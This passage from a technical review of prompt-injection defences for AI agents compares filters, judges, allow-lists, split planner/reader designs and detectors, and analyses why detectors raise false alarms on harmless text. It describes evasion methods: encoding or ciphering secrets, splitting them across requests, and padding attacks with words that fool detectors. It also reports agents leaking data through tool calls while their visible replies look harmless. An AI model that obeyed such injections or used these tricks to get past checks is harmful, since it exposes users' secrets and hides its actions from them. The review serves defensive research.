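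This is strong evidence that screening incoming text can help, and it is the study's main result in favour of filters. It also suggests that a similar judge would probably have caught the Copilot email, which contained an outright request for the most sensitive information in view.

Rahman and Kim call the 100% an upper bound because they wrote the judge's question to fit the attacks. A general injection detector might miss these pages, and this judge might miss leaks that its question did not cover. They also did not test attacks designed to fool the judge itself. The judge might also raise false alarms on technical documentation, which often tells readers to sign a request or include a token. The clean pages in the test may not have contained such instructions.

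### Leaks that do not show in the reply

In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay looked at what the user sees when a leak succeeds. "Egress" is outgoing network traffic. They built an agent on the small open model Qwen2.5 7B and placed a secret in its context. When the user asks the agent to summarise a page, the system automatically loads the page's title, description and text. The attacker's instructions can be in any of these, including parts the user never sees.

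The agent sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those leaks, its visible reply remained harmless, so checking the reply would not have revealed that data had left through a tool call. Lan and colleagues say that output checks miss 95% of leaks, but they inferred this from the replies and did not report running any particular checker.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The secret was in plain view, the system prompt was minimal and the model was weak by current standards. The planted commands were also openly worded, unlike those that fooled GPT-4o. The 88% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a well-built agent. The 95% matters more because it reflects how tools work. An agent can complete the user's request and make one extra tool call, and nothing prompts it to mention that call.

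In half the runs, the instructions required the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each separately. This was harder for the model, and the share of runs with any leak fell from 99% to 77%. But the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in only 26% of the split runs, compared with 97% of the others. These figures are rough, since the paper's rate for the first three requests together is lower than its rate for the first alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

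### Checks that read the outgoing data

The simplest check on outgoing actions searches each request for the secret and blocks any request that contains it, unless the destination is trusted. Disguising the injected instruction does not defeat this check, because the secret still appears in the request.

Encoding a secret can get it past a check that looks for its exact text. Rahman and Kim added instructions that made GPT-4o encode the secret before sending it. These attacks succeeded 56.7% of the time with no check and 50.0% with an exact-text check. They then improved the check to undo common encodings first, and the leaks fell to zero. But it failed every time against a simple letter-substitution cipher that they had not prepared it for. GPT-4o could reliably produce five of the six encodings they asked for, so an attacker has several to choose from.

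Splitting the secret across several requests gets past a check that looks at one request at a time. Lan and colleagues recommend correlating requests, which could help, but neither study tested it.

Lan and colleagues tested two content checks. One blocked addresses containing words such as "password" or "token", and the other blocked values that looked random, as many keys do. No data escaped in 30 runs with either check, but these results are hard to interpret. The agent tried to leak data in 23% of runs with the word filter and in none with the randomness check, compared with 100% with no defence. Both checks act after the agent has chosen its request, so they should not have changed how often it tried. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret, but reformatted secrets should have got past the word filter.

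Developers can add content checks to an existing agent without limiting where it can go. These checks work best against careless attacks and accidental leaks of data with a known format.

A developer can also involve the user. OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard is meant to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks whether to send it, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI describes such cases as rare, which matters because an agent that constantly asked questions would lose most of its benefit. Lan and colleagues add that users often cannot tell whether a request is legitimate, especially if it looks like a connection check.

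### Checks that ignore the content

Other defences work without detecting the secret or the attack. An allow-list of destinations blocks requests to any address not on it. Splitting the agent into parts keeps the secret away from the part that reads untrusted text.

Rahman and Kim compared these with two defences that rely on the model to treat the page as data. One puts the page in a separate input channel. The other, SecAlign, trains the model to ignore instructions in that channel. All the tests used versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

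| Defence | Disguised leaks that succeeded | Encoded leaks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 0% |
| Separate channel for the page | 38.8% | 6.7% |
| SecAlign | 32.5% | 16.7% |
| Planner and reader kept apart | 0% | 0% |
| Destination allow-list | 0% | 0% |

The differences between the first three rows could be due to chance, but none of the three setups came close to stopping the disguised leaks. SecAlign was working as intended: it resisted a standard override attack in all 20 trials, while the untrained model obeyed every time. Its training covered text instructions but not tool calls, so the leaks show poor transfer to agents rather than failure at its original task.

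The allow-list's result was zero because the attacker's server isn't on the list, so any request to it is blocked, however the agent encodes or splits the data. Lan and colleagues also found that an allow-list stopped every leak in 30 runs where the attacker's server was plainly outside the list. Telling the agent never to follow instructions from web content still let 67% of attacks through, and marking the page as untrusted had no effect.

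An allow-list prevents the agent from contacting new places. That is acceptable for an agent that updates two internal databases, but a research assistant has to open pages that nobody listed in advance. Rahman and Kim do not know how many real agents could work with an allow-list.

A list of approved domains may not stop data theft. In the Copilot case, the data left through a domain on the browser's approved list. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can use compromised sites or legitimate ones that redirect visitors elsewhere. A domain list would also have allowed the GitHub leak, because the data went to a public GitHub page. An email tool's list has to name permitted recipients, since every message passes through the same mail server.

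When a system can't restrict where data is sent, it can track where the data came from. Rahman and Kim suggest marking the secret when it enters the system and blocking any outgoing request that derives from it, in any form. Lan and colleagues propose marking untrusted text instead, so that the system can stop a sensitive tool call influenced by that text or ask the user about it. Both ideas would cover encoded and split data, but neither paper tests its proposal.

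Tracking requires access to the system's internals, which a finished commercial product may not allow. Precise tracking is also hard with a language model, because anything in the context could influence anything the model writes afterwards. A cautious system would flag nearly every later action and keep interrupting the user. The closest measurement of the resulting loss of usefulness is for Wang and colleagues' method for tracing payment details, which lowered the completion rate on attack-free tasks by seven percentage points.

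The last approach follows the main idea of CaMeL, a 2025 design, and divides the agent in two. A planner holds the secret and chooses the tool calls without seeing the page, which is summarised by a reader that has no access to the secret. Planted text can therefore distort the summary, but it cannot reach the secret or choose a destination. Rahman and Kim recorded no leaks in 80 disguised attacks and 30 encoded ones. For the openly worded attacks, they report zero leaks in 100 trials but elsewhere mention a single slip by the planner.

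The divided agent produced a usable summary of nine out of ten clean pages. Rahman and Kim call this the friendly case, because the planner can decide to summarise a page without seeing what is on it. They note that losses were much larger in CaMeL's own evaluation on tasks where the next step depends on what the agent reads. To pay a bill, for example, the reader would have to give the planner the amount and account number from the bill, and it would pass on a false account number in the same way.

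## Why harmless text that resembles an attack is blocked

Detectors also block harmless text. PIGuard gave its highest score to a confirmation that a password had changed, and the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained flagged between 38% and 47% of their hard benign examples. The usual explanation is shortcut learning. During training, a detector learns to rely on a surface feature that happens to separate the attacks from the harmless texts, such as the word "ignore", and then flags harmless text that contains it.

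### How a detector learns a shortcut

A detector's training examples are labeled as attacks or harmless text, without reasons. Lek and colleagues point out that any rule that separates the two groups therefore satisfies the training objective.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless questions, and "ignore" appears in 600 of the attacks and five of the questions. A detector that flags every text containing "ignore" is right about 600 of the 605 texts it flags. On a test set from the same collection, its false-positive rate would be about 0.5%. In an office where one harmless email in 20 contains a line like "please ignore my last message", the rate would be 5%.

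Besides relying on particular words, a detector can learn to flag the imperative, because attacks usually give orders. It can also learn to flag a format if most of the training examples in that format are attacks. Fomin warns that datasets with only one label make shortcuts trivial to learn. Among the datasets Fomin collected, InjecAgent contains only attacks in tool responses, and another contains only harmless texts about prompt engineering. A detector trained on such a mixture could learn to recognise where a text came from instead of whether it is an attack. That may be one reason for the false alarms on ordinary tool outputs.

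Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, write the condition for a shortcut as

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z)

Here x is a text, z is its label, φ(x) is a surface feature of the text, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the labels are correct, the condition cannot literally hold, because the intent then fully determines the label and no other feature can be more informative. In practice, though, a word is much easier to learn than an intent, and on the training data it can predict the label almost as well.

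Shortcuts can cause a detector to miss attacks as well as raise false alarms. Kale and Vishwanath note that an attacker could place an injection where a probe that relies on a shortcut does not check.

### How Li and Liu built NotInject

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject to measure how much trigger words mislead detectors. InjecGuard is the detector now called PIGuard.

They started with a collection of known attacks and a collection of ordinary requests, both from public datasets. They counted the words in each collection and ranked them by frequency, with rank 1 for the most common word. For each word w, they then calculated

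Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless collection and R_m its rank in the attacks. A large positive value means that the word is much more prominent in attacks. The table shows how this works with invented ranks.

| Word | Rank in harmless texts | Rank in attacks | Δr |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ignore | 2,400 | 40 | 2,360 |
| recipe | 900 | 7,500 | −6,600 |
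| Tuesday | 9,500 | 3,500 | 6,000 |

"Ignore" gets a high score and "recipe" a negative one, as intended. But "Tuesday" scores even higher than "ignore", although it is rare in both collections. A rare word's rank depends on a handful of occurrences, so it can move thousands of places by chance. The list of candidates therefore needs filtering.

Li and Liu first asked GPT-4o-mini whether each candidate word was especially frequent in malicious prompts, and removed the words it rejected. Three people with security expertise then rated each remaining word from 1 (rarely appears in attacks) to 5 (frequently appears). Li and Liu kept the 113 words with an average rating above 3 as trigger words.

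GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences around these words. There are 339 sentences, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words. Li and Liu used a language model again to check the sentences for anything that could work as an injection, and then reviewed them by hand.

The three groups differ in subject as well as in the number of trigger words. Everyday questions make up 58 of the sentences with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. If a detector flags more of the sentences with three trigger words, their subject may be part of the reason. The sentences are also short and written by a model, and Li and Liu warn that they may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

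### NotInject results in 2024

Li and Liu tested the detectors available in October 2024 on NotInject, on ordinary harmless texts and on attacks.

| Model | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
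| Lakera Guard (commercial) | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 9.2% | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |

None of the four open injection detectors let through more than 57% of the sentences in NotInject, all of which are harmless. Li and Liu describe this as close to random guessing, but that comparison is not very useful, because a detector would score 100% on this set by flagging nothing and zero by flagging everything.

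The three worst detectors also flagged about two thirds or more of the ordinary harmless texts, so trigger words were far from their only problem. ProtectAI v2 is better evidence that a detector can rely on trigger words as a shortcut. It flagged 14% of ordinary texts, but 24% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three.

Li and Liu also plotted ProtectAI v2's attention weights for the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" Most of the weight fell on "ignore", and the detector classified the question as an injection. This fits the shortcut explanation, but a plot of one sentence is weak evidence. Lek and colleagues also note that attention shows which words a model attends to, not which words change its score.

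### Newer guard models on the same sentences

By 2026, NotInject had become easy for many guard models. Lek and colleagues tested eight guard models on it, including their own LLaDA-Guard. Each cell of the table covers 113 sentences, so a rate of 0.9% means one false alarm.

| Model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
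| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Lek and colleagues interpret the rising false-alarm rates as a sign that Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard become more defensive as trigger words accumulate. Only Granite Guardian's increase, from 2 to 6 to 12 false alarms, is large enough to be convincing. The increases for the other two models rest on one to four sentences.

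These are content-safety models, and a model that doesn't check for injections is unlikely to flag a sentence for containing "ignore". Llama Guard 3 flagged one of the 339 NotInject sentences in both studies, but it detected only 28% of attacks in Li and Liu's tests. Granite Guardian, the model that can flag signs of an injection, did worst on NotInject.

Munirathinam's keyword tool has the same problem. It flagged about three of the NotInject sentences but missed nearly all the attacks in the deepset collection. When Munirathinam added a detector that also matches reworded versions of known attacks, the F1 score on deepset rose from 0.033 to 0.378, but false alarms on NotInject rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

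Content-safety models have their own trigger words. Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them, the largest Qwen3Guard model flagged 20%, and two versions of Granite Guardian flagged 27% and 72%. A low score on NotInject is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has learned shortcuts in general.

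### PIDS-Bench's hard benign set

Shire and Kim wanted harmless texts that a language model had not written around a list of trigger words, so they took 872 of their 1,472 hard benign examples from three public collections. Of these, 664 are real messages that people sent to chatbots, from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. They selected texts by subject, such as security, system prompts or prompt design, and did not check whether any detector flagged them.

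They wrote the other 600 for the purpose, with 75 in each of eight families:

- security education
- descriptions of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to test it
- analysis of attacks
- design of guardrails
- discussion of policy
- harmless commands
- fiction and role-play
- technical documentation

A false-positive rate is only meaningful if the texts really are harmless. One of the two researchers checked a sample of 200 and confirmed 197 as harmless. A second annotator, who could not see those labels or any detector's verdicts, agreed with the first about harmlessness on 199 of the 200. Mislabelled texts could therefore account for a percentage point or two of the false-positive rate, but not for false alarms on a third of the set. The first annotator judged only 129 of the 200 to be close to security topics, so many texts in the set are less like attacks than its name suggests.

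The best detector that Shire and Kim trained, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test set and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts in it. But it flagged 31% of the public hard benign texts and 48% of the written ones. The table compares it with their other two detectors and four ready-made models. The figures for DeBERTa and DistilBERT are averages over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

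| Model | Public texts flagged | Written texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on PIDS-Bench | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT, trained on PIDS-Bench | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Linear word model, trained on PIDS-Bench | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 23.7% | 9.7% |

Whether the written texts are harder than the public ones depends on the model. ProtectAI flagged five times as many of the written texts as of the public ones, while Llama Guard flagged fewer than half as many. An operator who tested only on invented examples would therefore greatly overestimate ProtectAI's false alarms on messages from real users and underestimate Llama Guard's.

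DeBERTa-PI flagged more of the public texts than of the written ones, and Shire and Kim take this as a sign that the pattern comes from training on injections. Llama Guard also flagged more of the public texts, though Meta trained it on harmful content.

### Why moving the threshold does not solve the problem

A high false-positive rate can simply mean that the threshold is too low. To test this, Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on each detector they had trained, looking for one that gave an F1 score of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test set and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public hard benign texts.

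No threshold met both targets for any detector in any training run. Among the thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the linear word model. The lowest rate in any single run was 12.3%, from a DistilBERT model.

The F1 target rules out many settings that some operators would accept. F1 is 2pr / (p + r), where p is precision and r is the detection rate. With perfect precision, an F1 of 0.95 requires a detection rate of at least 0.95 / 1.05, or about 90%. When Shire and Kim dropped the F1 target and chose the threshold on the hard benign texts themselves, DistilBERT could get its false positive rate on the whole set below 10%, and even to 5%, but at a detection rate of only 79%. Operators can't choose a threshold this way because they don't have correct labels for their own traffic.

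Changing the threshold makes so little difference because most scores are close to 0 or 1. In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of the hard benign examples scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Only about 75 of the 1,472 examples fell in between, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would remove at most about 75 false alarms. Lek and colleagues saw a similar pattern in content-safety models. When they revealed prompts a tenth at a time, a single added fragment often raised the score from low to near certainty.

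Because so many scores are near 1, the best threshold may also be very close to 1. Shire and Kim chose their operating thresholds in steps of 0.002. If they used the same steps in the sweep, they tried nothing between 0.998 and 1, and a finer search might find a somewhat better threshold.

They also checked whether the detectors were merely overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing a detector's raw score z by a constant T before converting it to a probability:

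p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

For DeBERTa, the best T was about 2, which lowers the probability for a raw score of 4.6 from 0.99 to about 0.91. Dividing by T roughly halved the average gap between the detector's confidence and its accuracy. But T is positive, so dividing by it can't change the sign of the raw score. Every text stays on the same side of 0.5, and the false-positive rate on the hard benign set stayed at 38.25%. The order of the texts doesn't change either, so no threshold on the new scores separates attacks from harmless texts better than some threshold on the old ones.

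### Evidence from a model that uses only words

The linear word model is much simpler than DeBERTa, and its decisions are easy to inspect. It gives a weight to each word and each pair of adjacent words, then adds up the weights of the ones that appear in a text, adjusted for how common they are. Apart from very common words such as "and", "the" and "you", the words with the highest weights for attacks include "tool" (5.9), "internal" (5.8), "disregard" (5.2), "system" (5.1), "instructions" (4.5) and "hidden" (4.1).

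These words also appear in ordinary discussion of AI. Of the 872 public texts, 198 contain words for overriding instructions, and 342 contain words for systems, tools or context. The model scored two harmless messages at 0.72 and 0.85. The first asked why a phrase telling a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt would be risky, and the second asked for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks.

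The shortcut explanation is established for this model. Its only input is words and word pairs, so its false alarms must come from them. It also reached an F1 score of 0.966 on the ordinary test set, which shows that a detector can score well on such data using vocabulary alone.

DeBERTa considers the whole sentence, and its reasons cannot be read from a list of weights. Its false alarms look similar, though. It gives scores near 1 to texts that contain security vocabulary but do not try to override any instructions. Shire and Kim only hypothesize that it relies on the same kind of shortcut, because they did not examine its internal activity or measure how much each word contributed.

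### Sentence form and formatting

Shire and Kim also looked for shortcuts based on a text's form. Among publicly available harmless texts that are hard to tell from attacks, they tagged those that assign the model a persona, ask it to imagine a situation, or tell it to run something. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the tagged texts and 25% of the others. The gap remained when they compared texts from the same source, so differences between sources do not fully explain it.

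DeBERTa could easily have learned from its training data to associate assigning a persona with an attack. Role-play attacks make up about 15% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench, and they often begin by giving the model a persona. A user who asks a chatbot to act as a travel guide uses the same construction. The comparison between texts that assign a persona and texts that don't is only observational, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

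The share of texts that DeBERTa flagged also varied by source, from 37% for LMSYS-Chat-1M to 18% for the OpenAssistant collection and 5% for Dolly. The training data contained reworded texts from OpenAssistant and Dolly, labelled harmless, but nothing from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Shire and Kim made sure that no test text appeared in training, but familiarity with the typical subjects of those two collections may still have helped DeBERTa.

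Data preparation may have created another shortcut unrelated to security. GPT-4o-mini reworded every harmless text in the main collection, but apparently only about half of the attacks. A detector could therefore learn to flag text that doesn't sound like GPT-4o-mini, such as the LMSYS messages, which are in their writers' own words. This can't be the main cause, however, because DistilBERT falsely flagged only 0.2%, 1.0% and 2.9% of harmless medical, financial and programming texts from outside collections. It flagged 25% of texts from a European Court of Human Rights collection, though the rate varied widely between training runs. The linear word model also flagged 25% of them, so legal vocabulary may be part of the problem.

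Formatting is easier to test, because researchers can change it without changing the words. Shire and Kim made three versions of each of 333 hard benign texts. DeBERTa flagged 72% of the texts when they were wrapped in JSON, 80% when they were padded with other text and 92% when they followed a prefix resembling a system prompt, compared with 38% of the full hard benign set in its original form. The 333 texts may not have been typical of the set, and nobody independently checked that the prefixed versions were still clearly harmless. But the JSON result is hard to explain unless DeBERTa was relying on formatting. PIGuard also raised fewer false alarms when Liu removed the field names from tool outputs, which suggests that this ready-made detector relies on formatting too.

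### Removing the trigger words

Li and colleagues designed their January 2026 study of surface heuristics to vary one feature at a time while keeping every text harmless. To test trigger words, they planned to insert a word common in attacks into a harmless prompt and compare the result with the same prompt containing a neutral technical word of similar length. If only the attack word raised the false alarm rate, the word itself would be the cause.

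Li and colleagues base their published figures on a looser comparison. They compare NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words with a mixture of ordinary harmless prompts that differ in subject, length and author. They report that a single trigger word raises false alarms by up to 50%, but the sentences behind that figure contain three. They also report, without giving figures, that neutral words had no such effect.

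A second test is more informative. They deleted the trigger words from the NotInject sentences and ran the detectors again.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Three trigger words | Trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

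Deleting trigger words removed 85% of Prompt Guard 2's false alarms and 56% of ProtectAI's, which is direct evidence that these words cause many of the two detectors' errors. The figure was only 18% for Lakera Guard and 1% for Deepset, so most of their false alarms must have another cause. The exact percentages are uncertain because deleting words can leave a broken sentence, which a detector might be more or less likely to flag.

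Lakera Guard flagged 58.5% of the three-word sentences in the newer study, but about 20% of the same sentences in Li and Liu's 2024 study. The product is closed, and a change of version or settings could explain the difference, so a buyer can't assume that a published false-positive rate still holds.

### Position in the text

Injections often come at the end of a longer text, so a model could also learn to use position as a shortcut. Li and colleagues tested this on language models trained to resist injection, not on separate detectors. They used SecAlign and an earlier method, StruQ, which trains a model to follow instructions only in a designated part of the prompt. Each prompt contained two unrelated exam questions, and they counted a reply as a refusal if they could not find an answer in it.

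On questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama 3 trained with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without that training, it failed to answer 0.5% and 4%. Li and colleagues conclude that the training made the model treat whatever comes later as untrustworthy.

The Llama results may have a simpler explanation. The printed template for Llama puts the first question in the user's part of the prompt and the second in the part reserved for input data. StruQ and SecAlign train a model not to follow instructions in the data part, so a model that skips the second question may be doing what its developers intended.

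The Mistral 7B results are harder to dismiss because the printed template puts both questions in the same part of the prompt. With SecAlign, Mistral failed to answer 1% of the first MMLU questions and 90% of the second. With StruQ, the figures were 2% and 62%. In another test with five questions per prompt, the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on, while the original model's stayed steady.

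Li and colleagues did not test how the position of text affects Prompt Guard 2, ProtectAI or any other separate detector, so it is unknown whether position misleads those too. They did test the defended models for a bias against unfamiliar subjects, and found that the models scored lower on science and mathematics questions. But that test had no comparison group of familiar subjects, so the drop could instead come from damage the training did to the models' reasoning.

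The deletion test has a similar gap, because Li and colleagues ran it on short invented sentences and Shire and Kim did not run it on DeBERTa. Deleting the security vocabulary from the 872 public texts and scoring them again would show how many of DeBERTa's false alarms depend on individual words. For now, the evidence that words mislead detectors on text from real users comes mainly from the linear model.

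## Training a dedicated detector on harmless look-alikes

Developers try to remove shortcuts by changing the training data. In the invented training set from the previous section, "ignore" appeared in 600 of 1,000 attacks and in five of 1,000 harmless questions. If the developer adds 600 harmless texts that contain the word, a rule that flags every text with "ignore" is correct for only 600 of the 1,205 texts it flags. That is no better than guessing, so the detector has to learn something else. How well this works depends heavily on where the added texts come from.

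### PIGuard and the single-token test

The developers renamed Li and Liu's InjecGuard to PIGuard because of licensing issues, according to the model's Hugging Face page. They trained PIGuard, a DeBERTa encoder, on about 61,000 harmless texts and 15,700 injections, mostly from public datasets. Those datasets had few attacks in formats such as CSV files, so the developers had GPT-4o-mini write 435 more attacks in 17 formats, including emails, JSON and log files.

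They then corrected for over-defence in four steps:

1. Train the detector on this data.
2. Give the trained detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flags shows a bias.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write harmless sentences around random combinations of one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and use a language model to check that the sentences are safe.
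4. Add the sentences to the training data and train a new detector from scratch.

The training set includes 762 of the 1,000 generated sentences, presumably because the safety check removed the rest. The method does not require anyone to guess which words will cause false alarms. If step 2 picks out an ordinary word such as "book", the only result is one more harmless sentence about books.

| Training | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
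|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 21.5% | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| Extra attacks added | 18.6% | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| Harmless sentences added, old detector trained further | 17.9% | 31.9% | 74.8% |
| Harmless sentences added, new detector from scratch | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Training on the extra attacks improved detection but raised false alarms on NotInject, the set of harmless sentences with trigger words, from 25% to 36%. Adding the harmless training sentences and retraining from scratch cut false alarms to 13% with no loss of detection. Training the old detector further helped much less, which suggests that a shortcut is hard to remove once a detector has learned it.

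Training on more harmless sentences reduced false alarms, but the detector also caught fewer attacks. With 500 sentences, it wrongly flagged 25% of NotInject and caught 81% of attacks. With 2,000, it flagged 7% and caught 71%. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average, apparently on the test sets, so the published figures probably slightly overstate the detector's performance.

NotInject is also an easy test for this method, because Li and Liu used the same prompt and model to write both NotInject and the new training sentences, and both contain one to three trigger words. They also tested difficult harmless texts from PINT, a benchmark by the security company Lakera that isn't built around trigger words. The false-positive rate on those texts fell only from 12.1% to 8.9%. Liu later measured a false-positive rate of 29.5% on AgentDojo's clean tool outputs. Testing single tokens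 cannot find a bias against a format, such as a list of named fields. The 435 extra attacks may have created such a bias, because Li and Liu did not generate harmless texts in the same formats.

*PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, reports a 30.4% relative gain over the best existing model in the average of three kinds of accuracy. In the preprint, that average was 83.5% for PIGuard, about 20 points above ProtectAI v2's 63.8%.

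### Hard benign examples in PIDS-Bench

Shire and Kim tested directly whether the benefit carries over to texts from other sources. They added 419 hard benign examples to a training set of about 27,000 texts. The new examples resembled the written part of the PIDS-Bench test set but did not overlap with it. They trained DeBERTa and DistilBERT five times with the additions and five times without.

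| Detector | Written texts flagged, before | After | Public texts flagged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

False alarms almost disappeared on texts like those added to the training data. On texts from public collections, DeBERTa did not improve, and DistilBERT's improvement varied so much between training runs that it could be due to chance. DeBERTa's combined false-alarm rate still fell from 38% to 18%, so a developer who looked only at the combined rate would wrongly expect fewer false alarms on real users' messages.

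Two more checks support this result. Shire and Kim gave the original detectors the retrained detectors' thresholds, and the combined rate hardly changed, so the improvement came from the training data. They also repeated the training with 100, 200 and 300 added examples, and false alarms on the public texts neither rose nor fell consistently as the number increased. Adding the examples did not change F1 on the ordinary test set but slightly lowered it on texts from medicine, law, finance and programming, from 0.960 to 0.947 for DeBERTa.

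The additions made up only 1.5% of the training set, yet they removed nearly all the false alarms on similar texts. The detectors may have learned to recognise the style of the written examples, which would be a new shortcut. Shire and Kim did not test that, nor did they try training on public texts like those in the test instead.

### Training for one application

An operator may need a detector only for the texts that one application receives. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained separate detectors for three chatbots, one each for questions about Python programming, films and stock trading. They used GPT-4o to expand 30 sample questions for each subject into 100. Each attack began with one of these questions, followed by a change of subject and a malicious instruction. Each harmless text had the same structure, but the change of subject contained a NotInject trigger word and the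 final instruction was harmless. Attacks and harmless texts therefore differed mainly in whether the final instruction was malicious.

Each detector's training data also included the public datasets used for PIGuard. On texts from its own subject, each detector missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.1% of harmless texts. ProtectAI v2 missed 23–31% of the same attacks and flagged 27–49% of the harmless texts.

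For those results, the same model produced the training and test texts from the same collections, and every attack was direct. On outside tests, the new detectors did worse than PIGuard. They caught 55% of BIPIA's injections, compared with PIGuard's 68%, and flagged 21% of NotInject, compared with 13%, even though their training texts used NotInject's trigger words.

Kholkar and Ahuja also report that, in five of the six subjects in their own tests, PIGuard missed at least 98% of attacks and flagged at least 98% of harmless texts. This comparison is not credible. Reversing the labels would make the detector almost perfect, so the scores look more like a set-up error than a weakness in PIGuard.

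Detectors for email agents show the same pattern. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained a word-based detector on BIPIA and on LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which contestants attacked an email assistant. The detector flagged 65.2% of the NotInject sentences held back for testing. After they added other NotInject sentences to the training data, it flagged 0.6%, while its F1 score on BIPIA fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. Raising the threshold instead worked far less well. A detector trained only on LLMail-Inject caught 36.9% of BIPIA's attacks when they set the threshold to flag about 5% of NotInject.

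The 0.6% rate has the same weakness as the near-zero rates in PIDS-Bench, because the training and test sentences come from the same set of 339. Hashmi and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows the weights of a word-based detector can add words with negative weights, such as "please" and "design", to an attack until it passes.

### What a linear probe measures

In October 2026, Kale and Vishwanath took the idea further by matching each attack with harmless cases that differ from it as little as possible. They studied probes, which are detectors that use an agent's internal activity.

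As a language model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe takes the hidden state at one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results:

z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant and p the estimated probability that the agent has just read an injection. The probe uses the hidden state at the last token before the agent's reply, when the model has processed the whole conversation, including the user's request. Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs across many of its products.

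### Passing the usual test with position and length alone

The usual way to train and test these probes comes from Dong and colleagues. They ran agents on AgentDojo and examined every moment just before an agent acts. A moment is positive if the latest tool output contains an injection, and negative otherwise.

In the version that Kale and Vishwanath examine, the negative examples come only from attacked runs. Suppose an agent has to pay a bill, and the bill file contains the attack. The positive example is the moment after the agent opens the file. The negatives are the moments before it opens the file and after harmless tool calls later in the run. The positive therefore differs from the negatives in timing, and also in length because an injection adds text.

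To see how much these differences matter, Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that doesn't use the model. Its seven inputs are the step number, the number of messages, the number of tool outputs, whether the latest message is a tool output, and the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output and all tool outputs combined. It scored an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91–0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97–1.00. With only the four inputs about position, the classifier scored 0.80–0.86.

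To check for shortcuts, Dong and colleagues compared scores on the training data with scores on attacks, tasks and agent instructions that the probe had not trained on, and found that the gap narrowed as the training set grew. But AgentDojo inserts its attacks in much the same way throughout, so position and length are as useful in the new cases as in the old ones, and this comparison would not detect a probe that relied on them. Better evidence for Dong's probes is that one of them scored 0.965 on a mixture of two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDyn, although injected text may lengthen the outputs there too.

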